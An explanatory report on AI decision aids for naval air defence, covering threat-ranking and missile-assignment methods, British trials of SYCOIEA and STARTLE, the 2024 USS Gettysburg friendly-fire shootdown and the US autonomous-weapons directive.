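**Fixed rules** can produce that list in a few lines of code. For example, the software could remove every friendly track and every track that will pass more than 5 kilometres away, then sort the rest by time. An officer can check the result by hand. However, the distance cutoff can exclude real threats. A missile on course to pass at 5.1 kilometres does not appear until it turns slightly, and an aircraft like A could launch a missile without coming any closer. Designers can add points for altitude, radar emissions or a missing IFF reply, but somebody then has to decide how many points each is worth.

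**Bayesian methods** replace the points with probabilities. Suppose that one in 100 unidentified tracks near the ship is hostile, so the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that 95 per cent of hostile aircraft fail to answer an IFF query, compared with 10 per cent of harmless ones, and that 90 per cent of hostile aircraft head for the ship, compared with 20 per cent of harmless ones. For a track that does both, the odds become:

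(1/99) × (95/10) × (90/20) ≈ 0.43

That is a 30 per cent probability that the track is hostile. If one track in ten were hostile to begin with, the same evidence would give 83 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting figure, which Patriot's classification criteria did not take into account in 2003, when nearly everything over Iraq was friendly. Further evidence can also lower the probability from 30 per cent to about 5, for example if the aircraft is climbing steadily and steady climbs are eight times as common among harmless aircraft as among hostile ones.

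This calculation treats the pieces of evidence as independent, but often they aren't. The Tornado's transponder probably lost power, which could have stopped it from replying in either of its IFF modes. The calculation would then count the two missing replies as two signs of hostility, although a single fault explained both. A Bayesian network accounts for this by mapping which facts depend on which others, with a table of probabilities for each fact. Experts can estimate these probabilities, or engineers can fit them to data. In the second case the network is also a form of machine learning, so the categories overlap.

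**Machine learning** more often means fitting a model to thousands of recorded or simulated tracks, each labelled as a threat or not. The model may find combinations of speed, turn and altitude that no expert would have written down. But navies have few recordings of real attacks, so many hostile examples have to come from simulations and exercises. If all the missiles in the training data came from the same launch site, the model might learn to detect that direction rather than missiles. Because the model has no written rules, nobody could find this mistake by reading them.

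STARTLE uses at least some machine learning. An early report, ITPro's *AI will help Royal Navy warships detect combat threats*, describes a combination of algorithms that is modelled on how the brain learns to fear something and can learn to detect threats more easily. Mike Hook, STARTLE's lead software architect, said in Silicon UK's *Royal Navy Will Use AI To Detect Threats In Maritime Combat* that the first two phases of the project had applied these techniques successfully to real data. Roke calls the design "explainable", but its announcement gives no example of an explanation and does not say whether operators found one useful. Dstl says only that SYCOIEA uses "AI techniques" to assess whether tracks are threats. This could mean any of the methods above, which would need quite different checks.

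All of these systems rank aircraft by threat, so one is always at the top of the list, even when every aircraft on it is harmless. This is easy to overlook on a busy screen. An officer needs to know how dangerous the top aircraft is, and its position does not show that.

### Sharing out the missiles

Once the software has given each threat a value, it has to decide which weapons to use against which threats. The textbook version of this problem is to minimise the damage expected from whatever gets through:

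minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vⱼ is the value of threat j, meaning the harm it would do if it got through, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i stops threat j. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i is assigned to threat j and 0 if not, and each weapon can go to only one threat. The product is the chance that a threat survives every weapon sent against it.

Suppose a ship has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of success, and faces two threats with values of 10 and 6. The main options are:

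| Interceptors at the first threat | Interceptors at the second | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.027 + 6 = 6.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.70 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.09 = 3.54 |

In this example, the software can find the best answer by assigning one missile at a time to the threat where it reduces the expected loss most. The first missile reduces the expected loss by 7 if it goes to the first threat and by 4.2 if it goes to the second. A second missile at the first threat would reduce it by only another 2.1, so the second missile goes to the second threat and the third goes to the first. This method always works when all the weapons are equally effective against a given threat. When they differ, it can miss the best answer, and checking every possibility soon becomes impractical because twenty interceptors and ten threats allow 10²⁰ assignments.

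In this example, the software's choice depends mostly on which threat has the higher value. It would make the same choice if the values were 8.1 and 8.0. It would send all three missiles at the first threat only if that threat's value were more than about 11 times the other's. When the values are close, a small error in threat evaluation can therefore move a missile from one target to the other.

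If the first track is actually a friendly aircraft, the software still sends two missiles at it, because the formula contains no term for identity. If the missiles work as well against the aircraft as against an attacker, they have a 91 per cent chance of shooting it down. The ship is also less protected, because the real threat faces only one interceptor and has a 30 per cent chance of getting through. Three interceptors would have cut that to under 3 per cent. Better optimisation would not prevent this, because the software has optimised the formula correctly.

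Designers could put identity into the sum. If q is the probability that a track is hostile and C is the harm done by shooting down a friendly aircraft, firing reduces the expected loss only when:

qV > (1 − q)C

With V at 10 and C at 100, the software should hold fire unless the probability that the track is hostile is at least 91 per cent. This is better than leaving identity out, but someone has to choose C, which means deciding in advance how many lives aboard an aircraft to weigh against the risk to the ship. The value of q also still comes from the identification process, so if a crew or program wrongly puts it at 99 per cent, the software will make the same bad recommendation as before.

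### What Dstl measured in the laboratory

Dstl published some findings from a later project, Intelligent Ship, though not from the sea trial. Intelligent Ship connected SYCOIEA to about ten other experimental programs for tasks such as navigation, damage control and reading orders. Military advisers played the captain, the air-warfare officer and other members of a warship's crew in a simulated blockade of the English Channel. In the final evaluation, they completed five runs, some with the programs sharing information and some with each program working alone, and filled in questionnaires about workload, awareness and trust.

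Cooke and Tate report that the advisers felt less rushed when the programs were connected. But in the planning and transit parts of the scenario, their awareness of the situation got worse and their general willingness to trust automation fell. One possible reason is that people who let software work out a plan understand the plan less well. Another is that the advisers did the connected runs first, so they knew the scenario better by the time they did the others. Cooke and Tate call the results only "indicative". There were few advisers, all of them experienced officers with little training on the new programs. The results also cover the whole collection of software, so they can't show how SYCOIEA alone affected its users.

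In the first two evaluations, operators kept asking each other aloud whether the system was doing what they had told it to do, because many of its automatic processes gave them little or no confirmation. The developers built a status display to fix this, but the server could not run it alongside everything else during the final evaluation.

The project also had to handle conflicting advice from two programs, a problem that does not arise with a single aid. For example, turning the ship may give a weapon a clear line of fire but take the ship towards other traffic. Another program resolved conflicts between SYCOIEA and the navigation software. The officer therefore does not have to compare their recommendations by hand, but may never learn that they conflicted.

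Cooke and Tate considered it impractical to compare the new system with an existing operations room, because the new system was immature and its users had barely practised with it, while the existing room had mature equipment and well-trained crews. That is a fair reason when all of a ship's software is new. It is a weaker reason for not making a comparison with the 2021 aids, which ran alongside the ships' normal combat systems. The TADMUS display also ran alongside the normal system, and its researchers compared teams with and without it.

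Intelligent Ship had also used only clean, simulated data, and Cooke and Tate wrote that the project had not yet considered safety approval in detail. In April 2023, nearly two years after the sea trial, they still called SYCOIEA a "research demonstrator".

### What navies have fielded since

By late October 2026 the systems closest to this kind of work had reached very different stages:

| System | Role | Status | Who approves firing |
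|---|---|---|---|
| SYCOIEA, with STARTLE (Britain) | AI alerts, threat ranking and weapon recommendations | Tried at sea in 2021; no announced fielding | Operator accepts or vetoes, depending on mode |
| Integrated Combat System (United States) | Common combat software for surface warships | First version delivered in May 2026, with no AI decision aid named | Not stated |
| SETIS on Greek frigates | Combines sensor data and helps manage weapons | In service | Captain and combat information centre officers |
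| Next-generation SETIS (France) | AI help with identification, and engagement recommendations | Shown to the press in October 2026 | Not stated |

Most of the publicly announced British work since 2021 has been at an earlier stage than SYCOIEA. In May 2025 the government announced a trial at Portland Harbour, the third in a series called WINTERMUTE. About 200 scientists from Dstl worked with military personnel and companies for five days, recording radar, infrared and visual data from ships, vehicles and aircraft. The recordings are for developing software that detects and recognises targets automatically, and the trial did not test a finished system. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* states that such systems should "support, not replace" human decisions, but it does not specify who would approve an engagement.

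One British system with AI is in operational use, but it handles mission data for aircrews and does not rank threats to a ship. Daigle (2026), in *AI-enabled mission support system deploys for U.K. defense ministry*, reports that Thales has added machine learning to this software. The Navy's two aircraft carriers have it aboard.

**The United States.** The Integrated Combat System is meant to give American surface warships a common set of software in place of separate systems for different classes. In 2023 it was still a concept. Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, then the Navy's director of surface warfare, wanted ships in a group to agree on the best response, based on each ship's position and remaining missiles. He told Eckstein (2023), in *How the US Navy is creating the ‘nirvana of one combat system’*, that the key would be aids that help people make rapid decisions.

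The assignment formula shows what a group of ships could gain by planning together. Suppose two ships each have three of the interceptors described above and face the same two threats. If each ship works alone, each sends two missiles at the first threat and one at the second, and the expected loss is 0.62. If they plan together, they send three at each threat, and the expected loss falls to 0.43. This gain comes from calculating the assignment jointly and does not require machine learning. However, if a friendly aircraft is misidentified in the shared picture, several ships could direct missiles at it.

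Lockheed Martin delivered the first version in May 2026 under the name Aegis BL9.C3.0. Taylor (2026), in *Integrated Combat System baseline delivered to U.S. Navy by Lockheed Martin*, describes reworked display software, a foundation for adding new programs and a plan to issue updates every six months. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Martin Advances Navy Combat Architecture With First ICS-Enabled Baseline Delivery*, the company's contract for the work runs to 2030. Neither account mentions an AI decision aid, so it would be wrong to call the delivered system AI yet, though Pyle's aids may arrive in a later update. The accounts also mention no change in who may fire, and this version builds on Aegis, where the crew decides how much the software may do by itself.

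The U.S. Navy already sends some changes to ships at sea. In *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, 2026), Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson describes how his office saw a gap in defences against drones during recent fighting and sent a fix to ships already deployed. He credits automated testing with making this possible and says that safety standards did not suffer. Fast updates are valuable when an enemy changes tactics, but they also change the system that the crew has learned to supervise. An officer who knows from months of experience which tracks the software tends to mislabel may have to learn this again after an update. The problem would be greater with machine-learning models, which the Navy plans to retrain on data collected aboard ship, according to FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026).

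Other American projects use AI for different decisions. The US Navy intends to put AI in its Maritime Operations Centers, the headquarters that direct fleets, to recommend courses of action to commanders (Taylor, 2026, *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*). In late October 2026, Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) announced software for detecting other vessels. An error in either system could mislead a crew about what is nearby, but neither would choose a missile for an air-defence engagement.

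**France and Greece.** SETIS is the combat system that the French shipbuilder Naval Group makes for its FDI frigates. According to Shephard Media's *The FDI frigate*, France put its first FDI into service in October 2025, and Greece commissioned its first ship of the class two months later. Stoxos' *Combat Management System SETIS* (2026), a Greek news article, credits AI in its headline, but the functions it describes are those of an ordinary combat system: combining sensor data, presenting the tactical picture and supporting the use of weapons. According to the article, the captain and the officers in the combat information centre decide whether to use weapons under the rules of engagement. The article is a secondary source, but it is clearer about who has authority than any of the announcements about AI.

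The next generation of Naval Group's SETIS combat management system, which the company showed to journalists before the Euronaval trade fair in October 2026, would go further. Naval News' *Inside Naval Group's Next-Gen SETIS Combat Management System* (2026) describes AI programs that help classify and identify contacts, compare their behaviour with past intelligence to find anything unusual, and recommend actions "for both threat identification and weapon engagement". The system could therefore misidentify a contact and also recommend how to engage it. The article's statement that SETIS keeps "the human in the loop when it matters most" refers to cyberattacks on the ship, and the article does not say who would approve a missile launch.

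Naval Group also advertises that crews could receive new threat-assessment software during operations without restarting the system or going through lengthy requalification. But requalification is one of the stages where engineers can find out that a change has made something else worse. The company does not explain in its advertising what would replace it.

Earlier in 2026 Naval Group bought 20 per cent of cortAIx France, part of Thales's AI business. Naval Group's technical director, Éric Papin, told LeMagIT's *IA de défense* that the first application would be close-range defence, using AI to identify, classify and neutralise threats such as ballistic missiles and drone swarms. "Neutralise" could mean anything from recommending a weapon to firing it. Papin wants the system on ships already at sea as well as on new ones. The project is still a development plan, with about 15 people assigned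 to the first site.

### What a destroyer's officers would need

In July 2026 John Babick published a list of demands for shipboard AI in *Future Tech*, a section of the Center for International Maritime Security's website. He wrote it from the point of view of a destroyer's executive officer, the second-in-command. He wants the AI to be "bounded, transparent, and resilient", and his first test is whether it works when the satellite link drops.

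A ship can lose its link because equipment fails, an enemy jams the signal, or the ship stops transmitting to avoid giving away its position. Babick concludes that the software must run on the ship's own computers. STARTLE and SYCOIEA ran on computers aboard Dragon and Lancaster, so threat ranking can meet this requirement. Pyle's idea of ships deciding together meets it less easily. Each ship would need its own assignment software for when the links fail, and the crew would have to know at once that the software had stopped following the group's plan. Otherwise an officer might hold back a missile because another ship was supposed to deal with the threat.

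Babick also wants maintenance software to show the reasons for a recommendation and its confidence level. A sailor doing maintenance can open a panel and look, but an officer has much less time to examine the reasons for a recommendation to fire. A list of past patterns that would help an engineer could therefore be useless in the operations room. The TADMUS display's altitude graph is a better model, because an officer can read it at a glance and does not have to trust the software's explanation.

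Most of the uses he recommends do not involve weapons: finding recurring faults in engines, summarising logs, and bringing up the right page of a manual during a fire. He insists that software used to consult manuals draw only on approved documents and never make up a procedure. Mistakes in these tasks can also be dangerous, but people usually have a chance to notice them before anything irreversible happens. Crews could also learn from these tasks, at lower risk, how often such software is wrong.

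He worries as much about crews losing the software as about their using it. Sailors should trust an aid enough to use it "but not so much that they stop thinking for themselves", and a crew that depends on one may be in trouble if it fails in a serious fight. Regularly switching the aid off during exercises would keep the crew practised at ranking threats by hand. It would also let commanders compare aided and unaided work, a comparison that was never made public for the 2021 trial.

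## How USS Gettysburg came to fire on US aircraft in 2024

Babick worried about crews losing their software in a serious fight, but a crew can also lose part of it without noticing. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F jets over the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed. The watch crew did not know that the ship's equipment for recognising friendly aircraft was failing.

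The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. Gettysburg carried the Aegis combat system, as USS Vincennes had in 1988. The Vincennes crew misread largely correct data, but the picture displayed on Gettysburg was wrong because it did not show that the jets were friendly.

### Seven days together out of 45

Gettysburg was the air-defence commander for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts, so its captain, Justin Hodges, was responsible for protecting the whole group from air attack. The two ships had little practice together. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators as finding that the cruiser had operated with the group on seven of the 45 days before the incident. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds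 that a shortage of refuelling ships cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days.

The carrier had been in the Red Sea for about a week, and Gettysburg had arrived on 18 December. On 21 December the carrier group launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships there for more than a year. The cruiser's officers took no part in planning the strikes. According to the investigators, members of the watch did not understand when the strikes would happen, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. Air Force Times reports that the air wing's air-defence briefing lacked the air-defence commander's full approval and did not reach every unit.

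### Two missiles in about a minute

The times that follow are GMT, three hours behind Yemen. The strike aircraft took off at around 5 p.m. Link 16, the data link on which ships and aircraft share tracks, went down at about 6 and came back just after 9. The Houthis retaliated sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. The carrier strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to an official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Hodges told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to raise his concern.

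Later that evening the jets flew back to the carrier. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people aboard Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. The watch in the combat information centre was changing over, and the ship's helicopter was coming in to land. Two jets still in the air appeared on the cruiser's displays as "unknown", and the team mistook them for cruise missiles.

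Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The crew of the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, saw a missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second jet, which had recently taken fuel from the first, saw the explosion and then another missile following them. They considered ejecting, but the pilot lit the afterburners and decided to wait a moment. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. They landed safely on the carrier. The cruiser had also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

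At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer was the first on its staff to notice that an object others had identified as a missile was shown in blue, the colour for friendly tracks. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who ran the fight on the admiral's behalf, could have overruled the cruiser but gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. An order in the first seconds might have prevented the second launch, but after five minutes it could protect only the third aircraft.

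The War Zone also reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Both accounts can be true if the calls came from people other than the battle watch captain. The US Navy lets an air-defence commander act without asking first, while the admiral's staff watches and objects if necessary. This resembles having a human on the loop, except that the staff was supervising another crew instead of a machine. It has the same weakness, because firing continues if the supervisor hesitates.

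### What each fault hid

Several systems should have marked the jets as friendly, but the investigators describe a series of faults in them over the preceding weeks and hours. Press accounts give more detail about the faults than about what the screens showed, so the right-hand column below is partly an inference from how each system works.

| Fault | What the system normally provides | Likely effect on the crew's picture |
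|---|---|---|
| Link 16 outages and a fault in its position reports | Each aircraft's own report of where and who it is | No friendly marker from the jet itself |
| Stale IFF replies | The current position of an aircraft that has answered | A reply shown where the jet used to be |
| Missing Mode 5 replies | An encrypted answer that only friendly units can give | A jet that had answered looked like one that had not |
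| IFF not matching shared radar tracks | One track with the reply attached | A reply in one place and an apparently silent track in another |
| Main radar partly off for the helicopter | Continuous tracking in every direction | A lost track that may return as a new one with no history |
| Fault in the radar aircraft's radar | A second view of the same airspace from above | Nothing independent to compare with the ship's own picture |

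The long Link 16 outage had ended more than two hours before the launches, so it cannot by itself explain why the jets were unmarked. It probably contributed earlier, when the crew lost track of who was in the air while commanders were changing the plan. The investigators listed the position reports that Link 16 carries among the deficiencies at the moment of firing. The mismatch between IFF replies and shared tracks involved the Cooperative Engagement Capability, the network ships use to pool their radar measurements.

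In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described the effect of the helicopter landing. He wrote in early 2025, before the Navy published anything, and relied on unnamed sources. In his account, at least one operator received a valid encrypted reply from the jet. The ship then shut down a large part of its radar to avoid harming the helicopter. When the radar detected the jet again, someone labelled it a hostile missile. If this is right, the crew had the correct identification and lost it along with the old track. The altitude graph in the TADMUS display would have been little use here, because a new track has no altitude history to plot.

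Eyer also describes a safeguard in the missile system, which automatically sends an IFF query before a launch and blocks the shot if it receives a valid encrypted reply. But the system cannot distinguish an aircraft that did not answer from one whose answer got stuck in the ship's own software, and it permits the launch in both cases. The fault that misled the crew could therefore also disable this safeguard.

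### When a missing reply means little

Some watchstanders told investigators that the IFF system failed often. Those on duty during the launches did not know it was failing, because nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. According to Ubiratã Online, a Brazilian site that reposted Business Insider's account of the report, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's ability to exchange data early in the deployment.

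An invented example shows why this knowledge matters. Suppose that one in ten unidentified tracks approaching the ship is a missile. IFF and Link 16, when working, each fail to mark a friendly jet one time in ten, independently of each other. A missile never gets a friendly mark. A friendly jet then lacks both marks one time in 100, so the odds that an unmarked track is a missile are:

(1/9) × (1/0.01) ≈ 11

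That is a probability of 92 per cent. Now suppose that a shared software fault blocks both marks half the time. A friendly jet will lack both with a probability of 0.505, and the odds become:

(1/9) × (1/0.505) ≈ 0.22

The probability has fallen to 18 per cent, but the officer's screen would look the same. An officer who does not know about the fault will act on the first, higher figure. On Gettysburg, the belief that all the jets had landed raised the estimate further.

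Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This fits a form of automation bias in which people miss what a system fails to flag. The Patriot crew's mistake with the British Tornado in 2003 was different because the software had labelled the jet a missile. Gettysburg's displays showed "unknown", and on the published evidence, people rather than software made the "cruise missile" identification.

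Neither the Navy's summary nor the press accounts attribute the launches to an automatic firing mode or to machine learning. The investigators refer throughout to the captain's "decision", which suggests a person approved the engagements. The accounts do not specify which doctrine statements were active, or whether an operator or the software first marked the jets as unknown.

### The captain's share of the blame

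The investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent". (The War Zone prints "responsible" instead of "reasonable", probably a copying error.) In the same sentence, as quoted by Task & Purpose, they added that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the decision. They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that he had a poor grasp of the situation and his team could not help him regain a clear one. But they also found that he had been able to understand and reduce the equipment problems and the weaknesses of his watch.

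There is a good case for that finding. Hodges knew that commanders had sent extra jets to defend the group, because he had called to question it. That gave him a reason to check that they had all landed before treating an unknown track near the carrier as a missile. His ship's IFF had also been failing for weeks, so he could have known that a missing reply was weak evidence, even without knowing the cause of the failures.

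His decision was harder than this account makes it seem. The group had already shot down two real cruise missiles that night, and another one flying low would have left him little time to decide. He had not helped plan the strikes, and his watch team believed the friendly aircraft had landed. Asking the carrier would have taken time, though the lawyer's observation suggests someone aboard could have given him the right answer.

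U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that colleagues speak up, and keep speaking up, when the person in charge is about to make a mistake. Eyer gives an example from the carrier, where at least one person announced on the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly but did not press the point, much like the officer on the Vincennes who suggested that the aircraft might be commercial.

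The summary does not mention software, but officers who briefed reporters on the day of its release did. One said the fault in how IFF worked with other systems "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". He said more than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had taken part in the fighting, which had revealed a number of errors in the Aegis code that put crews at some risk. Another officer put the Navy's spending on correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident at over $55 million, slightly less than the roughly $60 million cost of the lost jet.

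If the fault was that widespread, another captain could have been shown the same false picture. But other ships had the fault and did not shoot down an American jet, so the fault alone can't have been enough. Misidentification was also not limited to Aegis ships. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 drone, which survived only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

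More seriously, Eyer alleges that the Navy's engineering command, NAVSEA, delivered the cruiser's software with faults that it did not disclose to the crew. He says encrypted IFF replies, Link 16 position reports, and reports from the electronic warfare operators could get stuck in it. By his account, one of those operators recognised the jet from its radar signal and pressed a button to report it, but the report never got through. He says NAVSEA had known about that problem since 2021. The Navy's later statements support him on IFF and partly on Link 16. They do not confirm that anyone concealed a known fault, and the officer who briefed reporters said the Navy had "discovered" how widespread the IFF problem was.

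Hodges could use his authority as captain to compensate for a fault he had seen, for instance by requiring a voice check with the carrier before any launch, but not for one that only the engineers knew about. If Eyer is right, some of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided that the ship could sail without its crew being told about the fault. If the engineers did not know either, the failure was in testing, and the captain's duty to distrust equipment that kept breaking down matters more.

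Part of the responsibility also lies with the strike group's staff, who had a better picture and the power to stop the firing. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of it too. When he approved the investigation, he wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and its lack of practice. He thought a correct assessment would have led to more questioning and better backup. One officer made a bad decision, but Wikoff's admission makes it hard to attribute the shootdown to that decision alone.

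The Navy had not finished the repairs when the report came out. The officer who described the IFF fault said the Navy was "on a path" to clearing the backlog of software problems. The Navy had also started 15 training initiatives. Better software would give crews a false picture less often, but the investigation showed that crews also need to know which functions are down at any moment. None of the officials' published remarks describe a display or procedure for that.

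### Redactions and conflicting accounts

The Navy removed the names of those responsible and any punishments from the public version, along with many of the conclusions. Breaking Defense describes it as the most heavily redacted of four reports on accidents during the Truman's deployment. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken action against "all the operators involved" but that he felt no obligation to publish the results. He did not say whether they included anyone responsible for the software. Members of the jet's squadron had seen an account of the ejection before it spread on social media. Investigators attributed the leak to the aircrew's anger that nobody seemed to be held accountable or to be working to prevent a repeat.

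Accounts of what happened to Hodges seem to conflict. Air Force Times and The War Zone both say he was "relieved" in January 2025. Eyer wrote that the Navy had not fired him and that he had handed over command during the investigation. Some of the confusion comes from the word "relieved", which in naval usage also describes an officer who hands over to a successor in the ordinary way. The Navy's summary says it removed the Truman's captain over a later collision because it had lost confidence in him. It contains no such statement about Hodges, so an ordinary handover is more likely than a dismissal.

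Several early reports were wrong or incomplete. The first official statement, quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, mentioned only one aircraft. The second aircraft's involvement became public through a source who spoke to Fox News, according to The Maritime Executive. By mid-January 2025, the Navy's second most senior officer was referring to "F/A-18s" in the plural (Breaking Defense, *Navy's vice chief speaks out on friendly fire*, 2025). An early report also said the jet was hit shortly after take-off, but the investigation found that both jets were returning to the carrier.

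Even the published findings have been reported inconsistently. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, then describes malfunctions in the cruiser's IFF and the radar aircraft's radar. The first statement might be true if "mechanical" excludes software and electronics, but a reader could easily think it means the equipment worked. Estimates of how far the second missile missed by range from "a few feet" to 100 feet. The higher figure fits the crew's estimate better, since an F/A-18F is about 60 feet long.

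### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Fourteen months later, friendly fire destroyed three more American jets. US Central Command said that three F-15E fighters had gone down over Kuwait at 11:03 p.m. Washington time on 1 March 2026, just after 7 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait (Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026)). The jets were taking part in the American campaign against Iran, and all six crew members ejected and survived.

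Central Command at first attributed the loss of the three US F-15Es to Kuwaiti air defences, which many people took to mean missiles fired from the ground. Within days the Wall Street Journal reported, citing sources familiar with the initial findings, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. According to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, officials had not confirmed this account. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays an account that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge because an Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers at a port, and fired after their radar showed jets approaching.

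In Kuwait, as on Gettysburg, people expecting another attack mistook friendly aircraft for part of it. The public accounts from Kuwait are not detailed enough for a closer comparison. They do not establish whether the F-15Es answered IFF queries, or whether the pilot identified them as hostile himself or acted on a label from controllers on the ground. If he acted on their label, responsibility would again be divided between the person who fired and those who supplied the information.

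No final findings appear to have been published. In September 2026, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that figures from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, listed all three F-15Es as lost to friendly fire. The figures don't explain what caused the friendly fire, and nothing published so far shows that any software played a part.

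## The US directive on autonomous weapons and the law of war

The captains of USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg each decided to fire, but American policy does not always require a person to make that decision. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, allows some weapons to choose and attack targets without human approval. Many such weapons that defend crewed ships and bases are also exempt from the directive's most demanding review. The law of war applies however a weapon works, and it places duties on the people who order or prepare an attack.

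### What the directive requires

The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". It also permits weapons that select their own targets once someone has activated them, so the phrase cannot mean that a person must approve every shot. A commander can exercise the judgment earlier, by deciding when and where to activate the weapon.

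The directive's definitions depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets after activation without further action by an operator. If the operator can step in and stop an engagement, the system is "operator-supervised", with a human on the loop, but still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous system, which has a human in the loop, engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though its software may find, identify and rank potential targets and time the shot.

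The directive's term "specific target group" covers a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a type of aircraft. An Aegis doctrine statement that covers any fast, low, inbound track describes a type. A crew that lets the ship launch on such a statement without pausing for approval is therefore operating an autonomous weapon system, even though the crew wrote every condition itself. The definition applies whether or not the system uses machine learning.

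All these weapons must undergo realistic tests, including against an adaptive enemy. A weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Its displays must give "transparent feedback on system status". Gettysburg's combat system appears not to have met that requirement in December 2024, when the watch crew did not know that IFF was failing. Engineers must also test later changes to confirm that these have not weakened critical safety features.

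For weapons that use AI, the directive also requires testers to check that the AI is robust and that engineers can reprogram it quickly, and people must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. For any weapon covered by the directive, the relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and data. A rule-based system meets that condition far more easily than a machine-learning classifier.

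Practice may lag behind these requirements. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Department's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the Department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The tenets come from a memo and are not binding, and some projects were in early stages. Not all of the projects were weapons, but the directive does require monitoring for weapons.

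### The senior review

An autonomous weapon outside the directive's exceptions needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding.

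In the first round, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that a test plan and a preliminary legal review exist. In the second round, they look for test evidence, trained operators, a completed legal review, and a way to correct unintended behaviour quickly. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

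Outsiders cannot tell how often any of this happens. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the Congressional Research Service, in a 2019 report, knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual systems. Human Rights Watch also asked who decides whether a weapon needs the review. The directive makes the service or agency developing the weapon responsible for submitting it, so in practice an organisation that wants the weapon makes the first judgement. If officials decide that a weapon is exempt, they must document the decision but don't have to publish it.

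### Changes in 2026

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, published an annotated copy of the reissue. His think tank introduced the reissue as the first major update since 2012, but Garamone (2023) wrote in an official Department news release, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core was unchanged.

A larger change may be coming. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, but as of early December the latest public version still appears to be the one from January 2023. The memorandum calls for faster AI adoption, systems that people can control, and respect for the chain of command. It does not mention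 the human-judgment standard.

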